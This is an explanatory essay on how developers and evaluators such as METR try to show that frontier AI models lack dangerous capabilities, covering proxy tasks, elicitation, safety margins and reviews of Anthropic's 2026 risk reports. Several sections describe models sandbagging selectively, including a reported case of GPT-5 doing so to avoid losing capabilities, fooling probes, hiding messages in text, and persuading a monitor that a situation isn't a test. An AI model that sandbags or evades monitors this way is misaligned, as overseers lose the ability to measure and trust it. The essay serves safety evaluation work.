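Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they have to test it on a substitute task. Clymer's analysis for Redwood Research divides the work into four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in for an intruder) that a model inserts into the company's code each month. It then builds a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous task or consists of easier parts of it. For example, the proxy could be a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor watches. Next, the developer gets the best performance it can from the model on the proxy task. Finally, it uses the results to estimate an upper limit on the measure of risk.

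Suppose the testers are worried about attacks in which a model finds an unknown flaw in a program's source code and writes software to exploit it. As a proxy, they choose a beginners' exercise in which the player clicks through a practice website and spots a well-known flaw. Nearly every security expert who can carry out the attack can do the exercise. Here are invented success rates for an expert and a model, assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently:

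| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the website by sight | 99% | 10% |
| Spotting a well-known flaw | 99% | 99% |
| Whole exercise | 98% | 10% |
| Finding an unknown flaw in source code | 30% | 60% |
| Writing software to exploit it | 80% | 70% |
| Whole attack | 24% | 42% |

The model fails the exercise nine times out of ten, yet it would succeed at the attack more often than the expert. Testers who assumed that a model that fails the easier task must also fail the harder one would be wrong, because they ranked the tasks by how hard people find them. The exercise requires operating a website by sight, which this model does poorly, and the attack doesn't. METR found that real models had far shorter time horizons for using a computer by sight than for software work.

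Testers can avoid the mistake by testing a step the attack requires. A model can't complete the whole attack more often than it completes a necessary step, so a 2% success rate at finding unknown flaws would limit the attack's success rate to 2% per attempt, however good the model was at the other steps. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of test a bottleneck assessment. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers check whether the model can help novices complete laboratory procedures. If it can't, the bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model.

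But attackers may get around a supposedly necessary step by a route that the experts haven't thought of. For example, an attacker who can't find a flaw may trick an employee into giving away a password. The best way to address this is to simulate most of the threat from start to finish, so that testers don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare the success rates. Such studies are expensive, and small ones can miss a real effect. If the model doubled the novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, a standard statistical test would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

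### Eliciting more than users will

Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a person could make the model with prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning, so the developer hires a red team to stand in for the worst users. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model could become by itself, if something in real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. For this, the developer prepares a version of the model to stand in for the worst case, such as one that no longer sandbags. In both cases the substitute has to be at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

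For human users, the comparison is mostly of labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing. Evaluators often have far fewer resources than that. When METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent about one working day eliciting the abilities of each, and it warned that other scaffolds might work much better. Its preliminary analysis suggested, though, that a larger token budget would not have helped most of the models much.

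Clymer concedes that no red team can match everyone who experiments with a model after its release. A developer can reply that those people publish much of what they discover. Lone attackers will mostly rely on the published methods, and the red team can use the same ones the next time it tests the model. Retesting works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, a later test may show that the model has become dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies.

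### A model that holds back

Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Prompting this version is convenient because they can use the same model for every test. According to Clymer, anyone who relies on this method has to defend three claims.

The developer must first list the ways the model might underperform. It might sandbag, still be averse to causing harm, or imitate people. For example, a model asked to fool a probe that detects harmful thoughts might write what a person would say in reply, without working out how to fool the probe.

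The helpful-only training must also have removed most of these behaviours, which it can do only if they appear during training. An aversion to harm probably will appear if the developer includes some dangerous tasks. Finally, any behaviours that the training missed must be unlikely. Sandbagging is the main worry here, because a model could sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most and so hardly ever do it in training.

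The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, or on tasks like it. This requires three other claims, any of which can fail: that a model which sandbags on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks, that the training signal penalises sandbagging, and that training removes what it penalises. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, such as colluding with another model, a random split puts that task in the test half 50% of the time. Training on the other half may then leave the sandbagging untouched, as happened when Oak was trained on other tests in the auditing game.

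The claim that training penalises underperformance is weakest when the training data consists of human demonstrations, since the best strategy for a model may be one that no person would think of. Clymer gives the example of a model that recognises the author of an anonymous Twitter account from the writing style, and uses this to convince a monitor that the situation isn't a test. A safety tester in a hurry is unlikely to notice such a fact, let alone demonstrate how to use it. Models might also be good at particular ways of hiding messages in ordinary text, and people might not guess which ones. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations of these tasks could therefore produce a low score even if the model is capable of doing them well.

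People can partly make up for this by taking more time, since someone can spend a week on a demonstration of something a model does in five minutes. Reinforcement learning can also search for strategies that suit the model, but there may be too many to try. If a model seems to be avoiding a promising strategy, a person can tell it to use that strategy and check that it does.

Models can often distinguish their own text from text by others, so a model could imitate demonstrations faithfully during fine-tuning but keep sandbagging when it generates its own answers. One countermeasure is to insert human-written passages into the model's output at irregular points, so that it can't predict which kind of text comes next.

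The best defence of the third premise is that sandbagging is hard to do well. A model that sandbags on a few tasks leaves odd gaps in its results, such as failing problems that are easier than others it solves. One that sandbags on many tasks is more likely to do so in training, where developers are trying to improve it. But this argument is weak for abilities that nobody knows how to predict. Clymer has no idea how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal states to fool a probe, so a low score there would not look suspicious. Clymer also doubted that the models of the time could sandbag so selectively, but that defence is weaker now that GPT-5 has sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities.

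Testing the elicitation method on models with known hidden abilities helps, but experimenters can only check whether it recovers abilities they can already bring out some other way, for example with a password. The method might still miss abilities that nobody has seen yet.

### The margin for error

Even a test without these faults leaves some uncertainty about the real setting, where a user may make many attempts. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a necessary step, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^100). To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be below about 0.05%, and showing that would take around 6,000 failures in a row.

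A safety margin is the distance between the measured result and the level at which the model would be dangerous. Clymer thinks elicitation needn't be perfect if this margin covers what it may have missed. Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it solved half of a set of proxy tasks. Better elicitation once raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems by 29 points. An increase of that size would take a model that scored 30% to 59%, which is over the threshold, but would take a model that scored 15% only to 44%.

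The margin can also allow for methods that don't exist yet. If an enormous budget can make a model perform as well as ordinary models will up to a year later, the developer should allow for a year of progress. At the pace METR has estimated, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 4 in a year, so a developer who measures a two-hour horizon should plan for seven or eight hours.

These margins are based on past surprises, so they may be too small for the next improvement in elicitation. A wide margin is also easy to keep while models are weak, but it disappears as they approach the line. But a margin only has to last until the next test. How often the developer has to test again depends on how fast elicitation improves and how far below the line the model was.

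### METR's attempts to find an upper limit

The argument has become harder to make with each generation of models. In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on AI research and autonomy tasks. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities, because a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. This put the argument's second premise in doubt, so the low scores were only weak evidence that the models lacked the capabilities being tested.

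Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, and the finding that the model lacked this ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR noted. Even a unanimous answer from so few people would be weak evidence, because if 10% of all staff disagreed, a random group of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

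In May, METR published a review of that report. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument covered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

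In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. The tasks didn't establish a limit, because the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue. Its results also fitted the existing trend. METR's judgement is reasonable, but it rests on a few observed weaknesses and a trend, whereas the tests were meant to be enough by themselves.

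For later models, METR relied more on what the developer told it. It based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and background information about earlier models, and added a few tests of its own over ten working days. In its November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR considered the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the same month that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

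A safety claim can also depend on an inability argument more than its makers intended. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples had also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, it may rise with the next, more capable model even if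 nothing else changes.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do when its models reach certain capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. The first is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress across models in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup and the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration.

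By the second route, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold became a very close question. Its public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards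 thinking the models had not.

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates behind this:

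| Basis of the estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

An estimate of 1.9 with this interval can't show whether the speedup is below or above 2. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would easily count as a substantial part, but other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

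Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic then made two statements that seem to conflict. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic doesn't think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. A day later, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

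Both statements can be true, since the system card assesses one model and the prospectus assesses where Anthropic's research is heading. Research could be about to double in speed even if Mythos 5.2 can't replace researchers, because many models and people contribute to the pace, and none of them has to be able to do the whole job. Acting on a forecast also lets a developer take precautions earlier, because by the time a benchmark trend reveals faster progress, the research that caused it has already happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when.

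### When a developer can't show inability

Once a model does well on the proxy tasks, a developer can write harder ones but may not finish them in time. The developer can instead act as if the model had the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model can remove the identified bottlenecks, developers may add precautionary safeguards or go on to a threat simulation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 combines a claim of inability with caution. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but it still kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5. In cybersecurity, it included a safety margin by setting its filters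 to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Anthropic also controls who can use the full abilities of its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The argument for releasing Fable therefore requires evidence that users can't get around the safeguards and that nobody will steal the weights, but not that the model is incapable of dangerous work.

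Retesting is useful even when the model hasn't changed. Clymer suggests that developers treat each period of use as fixed, test under conditions at least as favourable to the model as the current ones, and repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. For example, a developer could rerun its tests whenever a new scaffold brings large gains on public benchmarks. If the developer still controls the model, it can then respond before attackers have had long to exploit the improvement.

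Evidence from real use can fill some of the gaps left by tests, as it did in METR's review of the February report. This evidence is stronger when people would be more likely to notice and report a success. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate an important field of research, some of its many users would probably have found out and talked about it within a few months. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence about weapons or espionage, because anyone who succeeded would want to hide it.

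Such evidence also arrives late, even for the developer. Anthropic warned in its original prospectus of 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration of its own research until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened.
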